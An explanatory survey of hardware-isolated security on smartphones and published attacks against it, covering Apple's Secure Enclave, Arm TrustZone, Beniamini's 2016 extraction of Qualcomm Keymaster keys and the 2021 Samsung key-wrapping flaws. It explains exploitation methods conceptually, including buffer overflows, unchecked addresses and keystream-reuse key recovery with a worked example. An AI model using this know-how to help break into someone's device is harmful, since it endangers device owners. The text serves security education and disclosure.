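# Attacks on smartphone secure enclaves and TrustZone trusted execution environments

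## How phones keep secrets away from their own main software

A smartphone keeps its most sensitive secrets, such as the keys that encrypt the owner's files and the fingerprint and face data that unlock the phone, where its main operating system cannot read them. It also checks passcodes there. Phone makers do this in three ways. Most Android phones use TrustZone, a feature from the processor designer Arm that splits the phone's main processor into a normal world, where Android runs, and a more privileged secure world. Since the iPhone 5s in 2013, Apple has put a second processor, the Secure Enclave, on the main chip of its iPhones. Some phones also carry a separate security chip.

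Security researchers have publicly broken several of these designs. Their work is the best evidence of how well such isolation protects secrets from people who have the device in hand and time to study it. It also matters for AI policy, because some proposals would put a similar protected part, a governance module, on AI chips to report on or limit how their owners use them.

### Why the main operating system cannot guard the secrets

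Android and iOS run on the phone's main processor, called the application processor. Each system has a kernel, the program that manages memory and controls every other program. An attacker who takes over the kernel can read and change anything the operating system can, including any key the kernel can access.

Both systems are large, and their makers repair them constantly. Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 flaws, and the worst let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by the user (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Apple's iOS 27 fixed 126 flaws in September 2026, 20 of them in the kernel (Ofonagoro, 2026, *iOS 27 Fixes 126 Security Flaws, Including 20 Kernel Issues*). In October, the 27.2 updates for iOS and macOS fixed a combined 286 flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*). Apple also sent older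 iPhones the fix for a graphics flaw that attackers had already used.

Many repaired flaws are never used in an attack, so counts of flaws that attackers have used are a better measure. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat intelligence group, reports 15 zero-days in mobile operating systems in 2025, compared with 9 in 2024 and 17 in 2023. Zero-days are flaws that attackers use before a repair is available, and these counts include only those that someone detected. Several attacks discovered in 2025 combined three or more flaws, so the number of flaws overstates the number of attacks.

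Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit, found by Google in 2025, for attacking an iPhone's main software. The kit contains 23 exploits (working attack programs) in five complete chains, aimed at iOS versions released between 2019 and the end of 2023. The victim only had to open a web page. One exploit ran code in the browser engine, others broke out of the browser's confinement and took over the kernel, and others defeated a further protection layer around the kernel. A customer of a surveillance company used the kit first, then a suspected Russian espionage group, then criminals operating from China and seeking cryptocurrency. The kit does not work against the latest iOS.

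Google's list of the 23 exploits includes none for the Secure Enclave. The thieves did not need one because their program searched the victim's notes, which a phone in use decrypts for its apps, for phrases such as those that restore a cryptocurrency wallet. Isolated hardware protects only the keys themselves and the passcode check on a phone that its owner has locked, lost or had taken away.

File encryption on iPhones is an example of this division. According to *The Secure Enclave*, a page in Apple's platform security guide, the Secure Enclave creates a temporary key each time the phone starts and sends it over dedicated wires to an encryption engine between the flash storage and main memory. The operating system receives the keys for individual files only in a form encrypted under that temporary key. To read a file, it passes the encrypted file key to the engine, which decrypts the key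 internally and uses it to decrypt the file. An attacker who controls the kernel can have files decrypted while the phone allows it, but cannot obtain the unencrypted file keys.

### Three designs and what they share with the application processor

*Breaking Samsung's ARM TrustZone* (Peterlin, Adamski and Guilbon, 2019), a conference talk by engineers at the security company Quarkslab, compares the designs by where the protected processor is located. It can be a virtual part of the main processor, a second processor on the same chip, or a separate chip.

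TrustZone is the virtual kind. The same cores alternate between running Android and the secure world, and both worlds keep their data in the same memory chips. To separate them, the processor attaches a single bit, called the NS ("non-secure") bit, to every access to memory or to a hardware device (Cerdeira, Martins and colleagues, 2022, *REZONE*). The bit is always 1 while Android runs. A memory controller holds a map of secure and non-secure regions and blocks any access marked 1 to a secure region. Code in the secure world can make both secure and non-secure accesses.

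The barrier therefore works in one direction, stopping Android from reading the secure world but letting the secure world read and write all of Android's memory. Some of this access is useful, because the two worlds have to exchange data and Samsung uses the secure world to monitor Android's kernel while the phone runs. Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) argue in *ASTER* that the access goes far beyond what secure-world programs need, and that it has made those programs a route for attacks on Android. In one class of attack, a malicious Android app gives a secure-world program the address of memory that the app has no right to read, and the program reads the contents and returns them. Google has begun to move Android's own security services out of the secure world and into virtual machines in the normal world, but phone makers still ship their own secure-world programs, and the virtual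 machines offer no protection against those.

A secure coprocessor has a core that runs only security code. Malicious software that shares a core with its target can sometimes infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and Apple gives the Secure Enclave its own core to help prevent this. The Secure Enclave also has its own Boot ROM (the first code a processor runs, fixed in the silicon at manufacture), random number generator and encryption hardware. It runs its own operating system, sepOS, which Apple built on a small kernel from the L4 family. Apple says it aims to keep user data secure even when an attacker controls the application processor's kernel.

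The separation is still incomplete. The Secure Enclave is on the same chip as the application processor and uses a reserved region of the same DRAM, the phone's main memory, where its data is encrypted. At startup, it also relies on the application processor to provide that region of memory and its copy of sepOS.

A separate chip, such as Google's Titan M, shares neither silicon nor memory with the application processor. Since the A12 processor, Apple has paired the Secure Enclave with a secure storage chip that has its own unchangeable code, its own key and a means of detecting physical tampering. The storage chip holds random data from which the Secure Enclave derives the keys to the user's files, and newer versions also count failed passcode attempts. Because the chips are separate, data must travel between them over wires that an attacker who opens the phone could try to tap. Apple encrypts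 and authenticates this data.

Phones often combine these designs. An iPhone with an A12 or later processor has both a secure coprocessor and a storage chip. Cerdeira and colleagues surveyed 17 chips from nine vendors and found security coprocessors on Qualcomm and Samsung phone processors that also have TrustZone. A successful attack on one part of a phone may leave another part intact, so which secrets are exposed depends on where the maker put them.

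### Privilege levels inside TrustZone

Arm processors run software at exception levels numbered 0 to 3, with higher levels having more control. In the normal world, apps run at level 0 and the Android kernel at level 1. Level 2 is for a hypervisor, a program that runs whole operating systems as virtual machines.

The secure world has matching privilege levels. Trusted apps run at level 0. One of them, Keymaster, creates and uses Android's hardware-protected keys. A small trusted operating system, such as Qualcomm's QSEE, runs at level 1, manages the trusted apps' memory and keeps the apps isolated from each other. The secure monitor runs at level 3 and is the only software that can switch the processor between worlds. Engineers call this arrangement a trusted execution environment (TEE).

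When Android needs a signature made with a protected key, it writes the request into a memory buffer that both worlds can reach and executes a special instruction that passes control to the secure monitor. The monitor switches the processor to the secure world, where the trusted OS wakes the trusted app. The app reads the request, computes the signature with the key, and writes it back to the buffer. The request comes from software that the design assumes is hostile, so a trusted app that doesn't properly check a length or an address gives the attacker a way in. Peterlin and colleagues called trusted apps the low-hanging fruit for this reason.

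Cerdeira and colleagues describe a typical attack sequence. The attacker first exploits a flaw in a trusted app, which gives control of that app alone. The attacker then uses a second flaw, in the part of the trusted OS that handles requests from apps, to take control of the trusted OS. After that, the attacker needs no more flaws to reach the rest of the system. The trusted OS writes its own page tables, the lists that translate the addresses used by programs into physical locations in memory. It can add an entry that points to the memory of Android, another trusted app or the secure monitor, and then read or overwrite what is there. It can also change the memory controller's settings so that the controller does not block this access. The monitor runs at level 3 and the trusted OS at level 1, but no hardware keeps secure-world code at level 1 out of the monitor's memory.

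Arm later added a secure-world hypervisor at level 2 in Armv8.4, a version of its architecture. Peterlin and colleagues expected this to fix the problem. Three years later, Cerdeira and colleagues concluded that most of the problem had moved up one level, because the new hypervisor has the same access that the trusted OS used to have, and an attacker who takes it over still controls the whole system. They proposed instead to use other hardware already on many chips, including a small auxiliary processor, to keep the trusted OS out of memory it does not need. After surveying 80 published flaws, they estimated that their design could mitigate about 87% of them.

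The amount of trusted code has also grown. Trusted OSes at first provided only basic services, such as secure startup and the handling of secrets, but now also run payment and media-protection apps, according to Arm's *architecting more secure world with isolation and virtualization*. Several companies write the code that ends up in one phone. Samsung phones with Samsung's Exynos processors ran Kinibi, a trusted OS from Trustonic, from the Galaxy S3 to the S9, then switched to Samsung's own TEEGRIS with the S10. In some countries, Samsung sells the same models with Qualcomm processors and different secure-world software, so a flaw in one phone may be absent from another that looks identical.

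### Signed boot

Isolation offers little protection if an attacker can replace the protected software, so phones check their software every time they start. The maker digitally signs each piece of software with a secret private key. The phone verifies the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to create new signatures.

On an iPhone, the boot chain starts in the application processor's Boot ROM. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the Boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to verify iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. iBoot then verifies the kernel before running it. On Android phones, too, each stage verifies and loads the next.

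The Secure Enclave has its own startup process. iBoot assigns it a region of memory, and the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM turns on the encryption that protects this region. The application processor then delivers the sepOS image. The Boot ROM copies the image into the protected memory before checking its signature, which prevents the application processor from swapping the image after the check. If the signature is valid, sepOS starts. If not, the Secure Enclave should remain unusable until the chip resets. On newer processors, a component called the Boot Monitor records which code ran.

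Signatures leave two gaps. The first is rollback, in which a phone accepts an old version of its software and loses the repair for a known flaw. The old version still has a valid signature, which proves that the maker issued the software and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is free of flaws. The second gap is the Boot ROM, where a mistake lasts as long as the chip. The maker can update the bootloader and the kernel but not the ROM that verifies them, according to lecture notes on iOS in MIT PDOS's *Case study*.

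### The device key and the group key

The chip has two kinds of built-in key. The device key, which Apple calls the UID, is a random number stored in the fuses of a single chip. Since the A9 processor, the Secure Enclave has generated this number during manufacture and written it to the fuses, so neither Apple nor its suppliers hold a copy. The group key, or GID, is the same in every chip of one model, such as the A15. Apple uses it to decrypt firmware, the device's low-level software.

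Software can use both keys but is not meant to read either. sepOS can use the Secure Enclave's encryption hardware to encrypt or decrypt data with the device key, but it receives only the result. The key stays inside the hardware, and the chip's debugging connections do not expose either key. An attacker who runs code inside the Secure Enclave could therefore use the device key during the attack but could not copy it.

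The device key ties data to one phone. If someone moves the storage to another phone, the files are unreadable because the keys that protect them depend on a number that exists only in the original chip. The group key has no such role, but anyone who holds it can read the encrypted firmware of every device of that model. They would still have to get past the signature check to run altered firmware.

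### How the passcode and the device key work together

A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, far too few for an encryption key, so phones combine it with the device key. When the owner enters the passcode, the Secure Enclave runs both through a calculation that it repeats many times, and the result helps to unlock the keys to the files. Nobody can do this calculation on another machine without the device key, so an attacker who copies the phone's entire storage still has to make every guess on the phone.

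The repetition also makes each guess slow. Apple sets the number of repetitions so that one attempt takes about 80 milliseconds, according to its *Passcodes and passwords*. The figure is the same as a decade ago, when Gruber (2016) quoted it from the then-current edition of Apple's guide. An attacker who faces no other restriction on guessing can try every possible code in 0.08 seconds multiplied by the number of codes.

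| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| Six digits | 1 million | 22 hours |
| Eight digits | 100 million | 93 days |
| Six characters, lowercase letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years |

On average, an attacker finds the code in half the time it would take to try every possible one, and sooner if the owner chose a common code. The slow calculation hardly protects a short passcode, though it works well for a long one.

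Short passcodes are protected mainly by the limit on attempts. An iPhone imposes no delay for the first three wrong codes, then a minute after the fourth, five minutes after the fifth, and longer waits up to eight hours after the ninth. The waits add up to 12 hours and 21 minutes. After the tenth wrong code, the phone disables itself until someone connects it to a computer. The Secure Enclave enforces the waits, and restarting the phone restarts the current one. Owners can also set the phone to erase its contents after ten wrong attempts.

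Ten random guesses have a one in 1,000 chance of matching a four-digit code and a one in 100,000 chance of matching a six-digit one. An attacker who bypasses the counter will find a four-digit code within 15 minutes and a six-digit code within a day, without learning any key.

Extracting the device key would be worse for the owner, because the attacker could then guess passcodes on other computers. With 1,000 computers, each as fast as the phone, an attacker could try every six-digit code in 80 seconds and every six-character code of the type in the table's last row in about two days.

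### Four questions for every attack

Reports that someone has "broken" a secure enclave or a TEE can refer to very different events. These events differ in the access the attacker needed, what the attacker gained, whether the result applied to one device or a whole model, and whether the maker could repair the flaw.

The access an attacker needs ranges from getting the victim to open a web page to taking the phone apart in a laboratory. Many attacks on TrustZone start with some access to Android, and it matters how much. Peterlin and colleagues aimed to run code at level 3 on a Samsung Galaxy S7. Their attack had to start from Android's "radio" group, a set of processes with extra permissions, and needed the ability to write files somewhere on the phone. That is more access than an ordinary app has, but less than control of the kernel. An attack that needs control of the kernel requires another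 exploit first, of the kind found in Coruna. An attack that needs the phone in hand is mainly a concern for people whose phones thieves or police might take.

These attacks gave attackers different abilities. Some attackers could only read protected code, which helps them look for flaws but exposes no user's data. Others ran their own code in the protected environment, which let them use its keys. Extracting a key gives an attacker more, because a copied key still works after the attack ends and away from the phone. An attacker who can guess passcodes without limit doesn't need to run code in the protected environment or obtain its keys, and the outcome is just as bad for an owner with a short passcode.

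The number of phones an attack affects depends mostly on what the attacker obtained or found. A device key opens only one phone, so the attacker has to start again on the next, while a group key works on every phone with the same processor. A flaw in shared code exists in every phone of the model, but the attacker may still need physical access to each one to exploit it.

The maker can fix a flaw in a trusted app, a trusted OS or sepOS with an update, but the fix works only on phones that install it and then block the older version. An update cannot change a Boot ROM or a fused key, so fixing a flaw there requires a new chip, and phones already sold keep the flaw.

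## Encryption keys taken out of Qualcomm's TrustZone in 2016

In 2015, the security researcher Gal Beniamini found two flaws in the TrustZone software of phones with Qualcomm processors. One was in a trusted app that helps play copy-protected video, and the other was in QSEE, Qualcomm's trusted OS. In 2016, he combined the flaws to copy the keys of Keymaster, the trusted app for Android's hardware-protected keys. An attacker with those keys and a copy of the phone's encrypted storage could guess the owner's passcode on other computers, where the phone's limits on attempts do not apply.

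Beniamini published the flaws on his blog, Bits Please (2016), and then showed the whole attack on his own Nexus 6, a Google phone, in *Extracting Qualcomm's KeyMaster Keys* (2016). Google and Qualcomm fixed both flaws, but the fixes did not change how Keymaster held its keys. That design had allowed two common programming mistakes to undo the encryption of a whole phone.

### Android's full-disk encryption

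At the time, Android encrypted all of the owner's data with a single key. This full-disk encryption was on by default from Android 5.0. The phone generated a random 128-bit disk key, encrypted it with a second key, and stored only the encrypted copy. It recalculated the second key from the owner's PIN, password or swipe pattern instead of storing it.

The Register's *Cracking Android's full-disk encryption is easy on millions of phones* (2016) explains the calculation, which has three steps:

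1. Android combines the passcode with a salt, a random number kept on the phone, and puts both through scrypt, a function that is slow and memory-hungry by design.
2. Android sends the result to Keymaster along with a package of data called a key blob. The blob contains a 2,048-bit private key in encrypted form. Keymaster decrypts the private key inside the secure world, signs the result with it, and returns only the signature.
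3. Android puts the signature and the salt through scrypt again. The output decrypts the disk key.

If *p* is the passcode, *s* the salt and *r* the private key from the blob, the key that decrypts the disk key is:

scrypt(Sign*ᵣ*(scrypt(*p*, *s*)), *s*)

An attacker who copies the phone's storage gets the salt, the encrypted disk key and the blob. The passcode is usually short enough to guess. The attacker still needs *r*, which is far too long to guess and which Keymaster never passes to Android. Without *r*, the attacker has to send every passcode guess through that phone's Keymaster, where Android imposes delays and can erase the data after repeated failures.

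The storage also holds a check value calculated from the output of the last step. Android uses it to tell a wrong passcode from a damaged disk. The check value does not reveal the key, but anyone who has *r* can use it to test a passcode guess without decrypting any files.

### A flaw in the Widevine trusted app

Beniamini started with Widevine, the trusted app that decrypts protected video. It was moderately complex, at about 125 kilobytes, and its makers said it was available on more than two billion devices.

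An ordinary Android app could not send commands to QSEE. Android's kernel has a driver that passes messages to QSEE, and Bits Please lists only four processes with permission to use it: those that managed the display, protected media, media playback and stored keys. Beniamini assumed that the attacker already controlled the media playback process, so a complete attack that began with a malicious app or message also needed a flaw in that process, but not one in Android's kernel. A process with access to the driver could load any trusted app on the phone and send it commands, so a flaw in any one of those apps was enough to get into the secure world.

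Widevine accepted about 70 commands. Beniamini compared them with the Android libraries that call Widevine and found a group of commands that no library used and the phones apparently did not need. One of these copied data from the request into a fixed area of the app's memory. The request also set the number of bytes to copy, and Widevine did not check whether they would fit. A request with too much data therefore overwrote the memory beyond that area, a flaw called a buffer overflow.

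QSEE's defences kept Android from reading the memory of trusted apps and kept the apps from altering their own code or creating new code. Beniamini got around the limits on code by overwriting addresses that Widevine relied on and making it run fragments of its existing code in an order he chose. He also had to guess where Widevine was in memory. A wrong guess crashed the app, but Android could load it again, so he could keep guessing.

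Beniamini checked the Droid Turbo, the Nexus 6 and the second-generation Moto X, and all three had the flaw. He thought it affected most Qualcomm phones of the time. Trusted OSes differ a good deal between processors, but phone makers used much the same Widevine app on many of them.

With control of Widevine, he could read QSEE's encrypted file store and extract the keys for protected video. He could also write to Android's memory, and in another post he showed how to use this to take over Android's kernel without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. But he could make only the requests that the trusted OS accepts from an app. He could not change the chip's fuses or get Keymaster's keys. Reading another trusted app's memory triggered a hardware fault that crashed Widevine, and only Keymaster contained the code that produced its keys.

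### Unchecked addresses in the trusted OS

A trusted app requests services from the trusted OS, such as encrypting data, through system calls. In many of these calls, the app supplies the address where the result should be written. The trusted OS can write to memory that the app cannot, so it has to check that the address belongs to the app. Without this check, the app can make the trusted OS overwrite the OS's own memory.

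Beniamini found that the QSEE call that returns a setting of an encryption operation made sure the address it was given was not empty but did not check whose memory it pointed to. He then went through the other calls and found the same omission in all of them. By storing a value of his choice with one call and retrieving it with another, he could write any data to any address that the trusted OS could write to.

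Rosenberg's earlier paper, *QSEE TrustZone Kernel Integer Overflow* (2014), describes a mistake in the QSEE function that decides whether a range of memory belongs to the secure world or to Android. The function added the length of the range to its starting address. If the sum was too large for the processor to represent, it wrapped around to a small number, and the function swapped the two ends and checked the wrong range. That check was faulty, but Qualcomm's engineers had written no check at all for addresses from trusted apps. They most likely considered the apps safe because every one carries a valid signature, but a signature does not help once an attacker has taken over the signed app.

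The chip's memory protection hardware blocked changes to most of the trusted OS's code, but not to the data the OS used to find the code for each system call. By changing that data, Beniamini could make the trusted OS run code he supplied.

This gave him control of every trusted app, including the one that stores fingerprints. He could also turn off hardware protections for the phone's memory, including the modem's memory. He could change fuses as well, which would unlock the bootloader on some phones. The attack followed the route that Cerdeira and colleagues later described as typical.

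### Why software could read Keymaster's keys

Beniamini reverse-engineered Keymaster's compiled code to find out how the phone protected *r*. The blob contained *r* encrypted with one key. It also contained an authentication code, made with a second key, for detecting changes to the blob. Keymaster needed both keys each time it opened a blob.

Qualcomm's chips have a device key, which Beniamini calls the SHK. As far as he knew, software could not read it. Keymaster combined the SHK with fixed pieces of text in its own code to produce the two keys that opened the blob. It kept both keys in its memory as ordinary data, so any software that could read that memory could copy them. With control of the trusted OS, Beniamini replaced a system call that Keymaster makes. The next time Keymaster made the call, his code copied the two keys into the memory that the secure world shares with Android.

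On an iPhone, every passcode guess needs a new calculation with the device key, the UID. A Qualcomm phone used its device key only to produce Keymaster's keys, which were the same for every passcode. Once attackers had those keys, they could decrypt *r* and no longer needed the chip.

The SHK stayed secret throughout the attack. Qualcomm already let software use this key without reading it, but that did not protect the encryption, because an attacker could guess passcodes without the key.

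Because Keymaster derived its keys from fixed text and a number fused into the phone, the keys also stayed the same for as long as the phone used that design. Someone who extracted them once could still use them after the owner had installed every update and chosen a new passcode. The keys were specific to one phone, though, so an attacker had to repeat the attack on each phone.

### Guessing on other computers

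Beniamini published his key-extraction code and scripts for guessing passcodes. The scripts took the salt, the blob and the check value from a copy of the phone's storage, decrypted *r* with the extracted keys, and tried each entry in a list of likely passwords. He tested them on his Nexus 6, which he had encrypted with the password "secret". The scripts were slow because he had written them in Python, but Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica that the lead developer of Hashcat, a free password-cracking program, was considering support for the extracted keys.

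An attacker who can spread the guesses over many computers will soon find a short password. A long, random one would still take too long to guess, and Ars Technica concluded that Android's encryption remained useful to people who had one. Most people don't use one because they would have to type it many times a day.

The attack mattered most for locked phones, but the attacker first had to run code on the phone to extract its keys. The Register suggested that police could install a modified version of Android on a phone they had seized. Even if this erased the phone, the attack could still work for someone who had copied the encrypted storage beforehand, because Keymaster's keys depended on the chip and not on anything in the storage.

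### Manufacturers could extract the keys too

A Qualcomm phone runs TrustZone software only if it has a valid signature. The phone verifies the signature through a chain of certificates and checks the root certificate against a fingerprint stored in its ROM or fuses, as Beniamini (2017) explained in a later post for Google's Project Zero. Anyone who can produce valid signatures can therefore decide what the secure world does.

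A phone manufacturer could therefore write a version of the TrustZone software that gives out Keymaster's keys, sign it, and install it on a phone that the police had seized. This would not require any flaw, and no security update could prevent it. Beniamini presented it as a consequence of the design and did not accuse any manufacturer of doing it. His post originally said that Qualcomm could do this too. Qualcomm objected that only the manufacturers can sign such software for their phones, and he corrected the post and apologised.

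Dan Guido, head of the security company Trail of Bits, told Ars Technica that owners might not have realised how many companies they were trusting. Google wrote Android, but a manufacturer that controlled the secure world could also help break the encryption.

In 2016, the FBI could not unlock an iPhone 5c it had seized from one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. That model had no Secure Enclave, and only software enforced the delays between passcode guesses. Apple signs its phones' software, so it could have produced a version of iOS without the delays. But Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Ars Technica that no signed software could read the UID and that extracting it would take something like an electron microscope. The FBI would therefore still have had to make every guess on the phone.

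How much protection an owner gains from a UID that Apple cannot read depends on the passcode. Without the delays between guesses, the FBI could have tried every four-digit code on the phone itself in minutes, so the UID would add little protection for an owner with such a code. If the owner had a ten-character password, the maker could help an investigator only if it could read the key.

### Replies, patches and phones left exposed

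Beniamini reported the Widevine flaw to Google on 27 September 2015. Three weeks later, Google told him that Qualcomm had already found and reported it internally, but that for some reason Nexus phones had not received the fix. He also found the flaw in firmware from the same period for other phones, including the Droid Turbo. Google sent out a patch on 14 December and made the flaw public on 4 January 2016. Beniamini reported the system-call flaw on 13 October 2015, and Google released a patch for Nexus phones on 2 May 2016.

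After the key extraction became news, Qualcomm said in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2016) that it had discovered both flaws itself and had made patches available to its customers and partners. Google said that it had patched the flaws and paid Beniamini a reward. Both replies were accurate, but Qualcomm's customers are phone manufacturers, and the history of the Widevine flaw shows that a fix could exist at Qualcomm without reaching even Google's own phones.

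Neither reply addressed how Keymaster handled its keys. Beniamini had shown Qualcomm his post before publishing it and described the company as helpful, but he reported that a solution was not simple and might require new hardware. He had suggested that Keymaster use the SHK directly. However, the chip also used the SHK for other purposes, which would be at risk if anyone could have data of their choice encrypted with it. Many Android apps also depended on Keymaster and might stop working if it changed. Qualcomm could not easily change the handling of disk encryption alone, because Keymaster could not distinguish disk encryption requests from others.

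Researchers at Duo Security, whose app confirms people's identity when they log in at work, told Ars Technica that an estimated 37% of the Android phones with the app had not received the patches and remained open to the attack. News reports of the time often gave 37% as the share of Android phones still exposed, although the estimate covered only phones with Duo's app.

Duo Security also published a much higher figure in *More Than Half of Android Phones Vulnerable to Encryption Bypass Attacks*. The company counted every phone without the May update as vulnerable, which was 57% of a sample of more than 500,000. This was probably too many, because the Galaxy S6 dominated the sample, and that phone has a Samsung processor and does not run QSEE. Excluding such phones would lower the figure and might account for some of the gap between 57% and 37%.

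The patches spread unevenly. In Duo's data, about 75% of Nexus phones and Galaxy S6s had the May update, compared with 45% of Galaxy S5s. An earlier Duo analysis, which SC Magazine reported, found that 27% of the Android phones it covered were too old to receive monthly updates. On some models, including the Nexus 6, an attacker could reinstall the old software after an update and use the flaws again. Qualcomm responded that its chips allow manufacturers to block this.

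### What Android and Qualcomm changed

Android has since abandoned full-disk encryption. Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *The limitations of Android N Encryption* that its main weakness on phones is that people rarely switch them off, so the keys stay in memory all day after the owner enters the passcode once. Android 7 introduced file-based encryption, which uses different keys for different files so that some can be available while others remain locked. According to Quarkslab, file-based encryption has been compulsory since Android 10.

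File-based encryption changes which files are readable and when. An attacker can still move the guessing to other computers unless each guess requires a secret that the attacker cannot copy off the phone.

To address this, Qualcomm's more expensive chips include a secure coprocessor called the Secure Processor, where Android can keep keys using a feature called StrongBox. The Secure Processor does not share a core with Android or QSEE, so an attacker who takes over QSEE, as Beniamini did, should not be able to read those keys.

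The Secure Processor still has to handle requests from Android, and its software has had flaws too. CVE Field Guide's *CVE-2026-25276* (2026) describes one in StrongBox that Qualcomm disclosed in June 2026. The code used a number as a position in a list without checking that the list was that long, a mistake closely related to Widevine's. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and affects the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 and 8 Gen 3, among other chips. An attacker needs only low privileges on the phone to use it. According to GCVE (2026), Qualcomm had disclosed another Secure Processor flaw in February, in which several tasks could release the same memory at once and corrupt it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no known attacks using either flaw.

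Qualcomm's *December 2025 Security Bulletin* (2025) includes a flaw in which TrustZone software follows an invalid address that it receives in a system call. Beniamini found the same type of mistake in QSEE ten years earlier. The consequences are smaller this time because an attacker can read protected data but not change anything, and the affected chips are mostly for routers and other network equipment.

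Another flaw in the December bulletin affects recent phone processors, including the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. Trusted apps have an interface for communicating with each other, and Qualcomm had left it open to Android, which could use it to obtain protected information. Qualcomm rated the flaw critical, but an attacker first needs high privileges in Android, and the standard severity score is only 6.7.

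Qualcomm's *July 2026 Security Bulletin* (2026) lists a cryptographic mistake in how some chips, mainly for cars and headsets, encrypt keys for storage. The software used the same starting value every time, but the method is secure only if the value is always new. The bulletin lists no flaw in TrustZone.

The Qualcomm flaw that attackers used in 2026 was in the graphics software, not TrustZone. Fidelis Security reports that Google found it being used in a small number of targeted attacks and that Qualcomm fixed it in March.

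## Samsung keys recovered through a cryptographic mistake

In 2021, three researchers at Tel Aviv University recovered protected keys from Samsung phones without running their own code in the secure world, which Beniamini had needed to do to copy keys from Qualcomm's. They sent requests to Keymaster that it accepted as valid, then calculated the keys from its replies.

*Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) examined 26 firmware versions for the Galaxy S8, S9, S10, S20 and S21. Except in the S8, Samsung's Keymaster code was very similar whether the phone ran QSEE, Kinibi or TEEGRIS, so one mistake affected phones with quite different secure-world software.

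### How Keymaster wraps a key

As on Qualcomm phones, Samsung's Keymaster encrypts, or "wraps", each key into a key blob for Android to store, and decrypts the blob inside the secure world when an app needs the key. An attacker who controls Android can read every blob, so the secrecy of the keys depends entirely on the wrapping.

To wrap a new key, a Samsung phone's encryption hardware combines the phone's 256-bit device key with a second value, the salt, to produce a wrapping key. Keymaster then encrypts the new key with AES-GCM, a common way of using the standard AES cipher.

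AES-GCM needs a key and an initialization vector, a number that must never repeat under the same key. The vector need not be secret, and Samsung's blobs contain it unencrypted. AES-GCM uses the key and the vector to generate a keystream, a series of random-looking bits as long as the data. It then combines the keystream with the data using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same keystream a second time restores the data. AES-GCM also adds an authentication code that reveals any change to the encrypted data.

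### What a repeated keystream reveals

The same key and vector always produce the same keystream. If AES-GCM encrypts two pieces of data, *P*₁ and *P*₂, with the same keystream *S*, the results are:

*C*₁ = *P*₁ xor *S*

*C*₂ = *P*₂ xor *S*

Combining the two results cancels *S*, because any value XORed with itself is zero:

*C*₁ xor *C*₂ = *P*₁ xor *P*₂

Anyone who knows *P*₁ and can read both encrypted values can therefore calculate *P*₂:

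*P*₂ = *C*₁ xor *C*₂ xor *P*₁

Here is the calculation for a single byte, where *P*₁ is a value the attacker chose and *P*₂ is part of a protected key:

| Value | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, the secret keystream | 202 | 11001010 |
| *P*₁, known to the attacker | 15 | 00001111 |
| *P*₂, the protected key | 92 | 01011100 |
| *C*₁ = *P*₁ xor *S* | 197 | 11000101 |
| *C*₂ = *P*₂ xor *S* | 150 | 10010110 |
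| *C*₁ xor *C*₂ | 83 | 01010011 |
| *C*₁ xor *C*₂ xor *P*₁ | 92 | 01011100 |

The last row equals *P*₂. A real key is longer, but the attacker only has to repeat the calculation for each byte. The calculation involves no guessing and requires neither the wrapping key nor the device key, so a stronger cipher would not help.

To use this against a phone, an attacker has to make Keymaster wrap a known key with the same keystream it used for an unknown one. This requires the same wrapping key and initialization vector both times.

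On the Galaxy S9, Keymaster's design normally gave all of an app's keys the same wrapping key. Keymaster calculated the salt from fixed text, an ID and data that the app supplied, and values describing whether anyone had tampered with the phone's software. None of these changed from one key to the next. The initialization vector was usually random, but Keymaster let the caller choose it. An attacker could copy the vector from the blob of an unknown key and ask Keymaster to import a known key with the same vector and app details. The attacker could then calculate the unknown key from the two blobs and the known key.

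Samsung registered this flaw as CVE-2021-25444. Shakevsky and colleagues used it to recover keys for AES and for two widely used signature methods, RSA and ECDSA.

Either a fresh wrapping key or a fresh vector would have prevented the attack. The S8 derived its wrapping keys in a similarly predictable way, but its Keymaster ignored any vector the caller supplied, so the attack failed. The weakness became exploitable only when Samsung changed the code for the S9. TechRadar's *Samsung reportedly shipped millions of phones with flawed encryption* nevertheless lists the S8 among the phones whose keys the researchers could extract. It also quotes Matthew Green, who pointed out that Samsung could have derived a different wrapping key for each key it protected.

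### Newer phones still accepted the old format

Starting with the S10, Samsung's Keymaster generated 16 random bytes for every blob and included them in the salt, so each blob had its own wrapping key. An attacker could still make the initialization vector repeat, but the keystream would be different.

However, the new Keymaster still contained code for the S8's blob format, which had no random bytes. A caller could select this format by adding one parameter to a request for a new key. The researchers found no Android software that used the option and concluded that it was probably left over. An attacker who controlled the software that passes requests to Keymaster could add the parameter every time, making every new key vulnerable to the S9 attack. Samsung registered this second flaw, the downgrade, as CVE-2021-25490.

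This kind of downgrade differs from rollback, in which the phone loads an old version of a whole program. Here the phone could be running the latest Keymaster, so blocking older versions would not have helped.

| Phone | Fresh wrapping key for each blob | Caller could choose the vector | Keys an attacker could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S8 | No | No | None |
| Galaxy S9 | No | Yes | All |
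| Galaxy S10, S20, S21 | Yes, except in the old format | Yes | Those created after the attacker took control |

The weak blobs also survived software updates. After an update, Android can ask Keymaster to unwrap an existing blob and wrap the key again, but Keymaster reused the blob's settings, including its format. Samsung told the researchers that it intended this behaviour, and that the S10 and later phones should have no blobs in the old format because they used the new one by default. That is true of phones that have not been attacked, but the attack creates blobs in the old format.

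### The access an attacker needed

Both attacks required running code in Android with permission to read the blobs and use the driver that communicates with the secure world. An ordinary app lacks these permissions, but an attacker who controlled the kernel or a system service, such as the one that manages stored keys, would have them.

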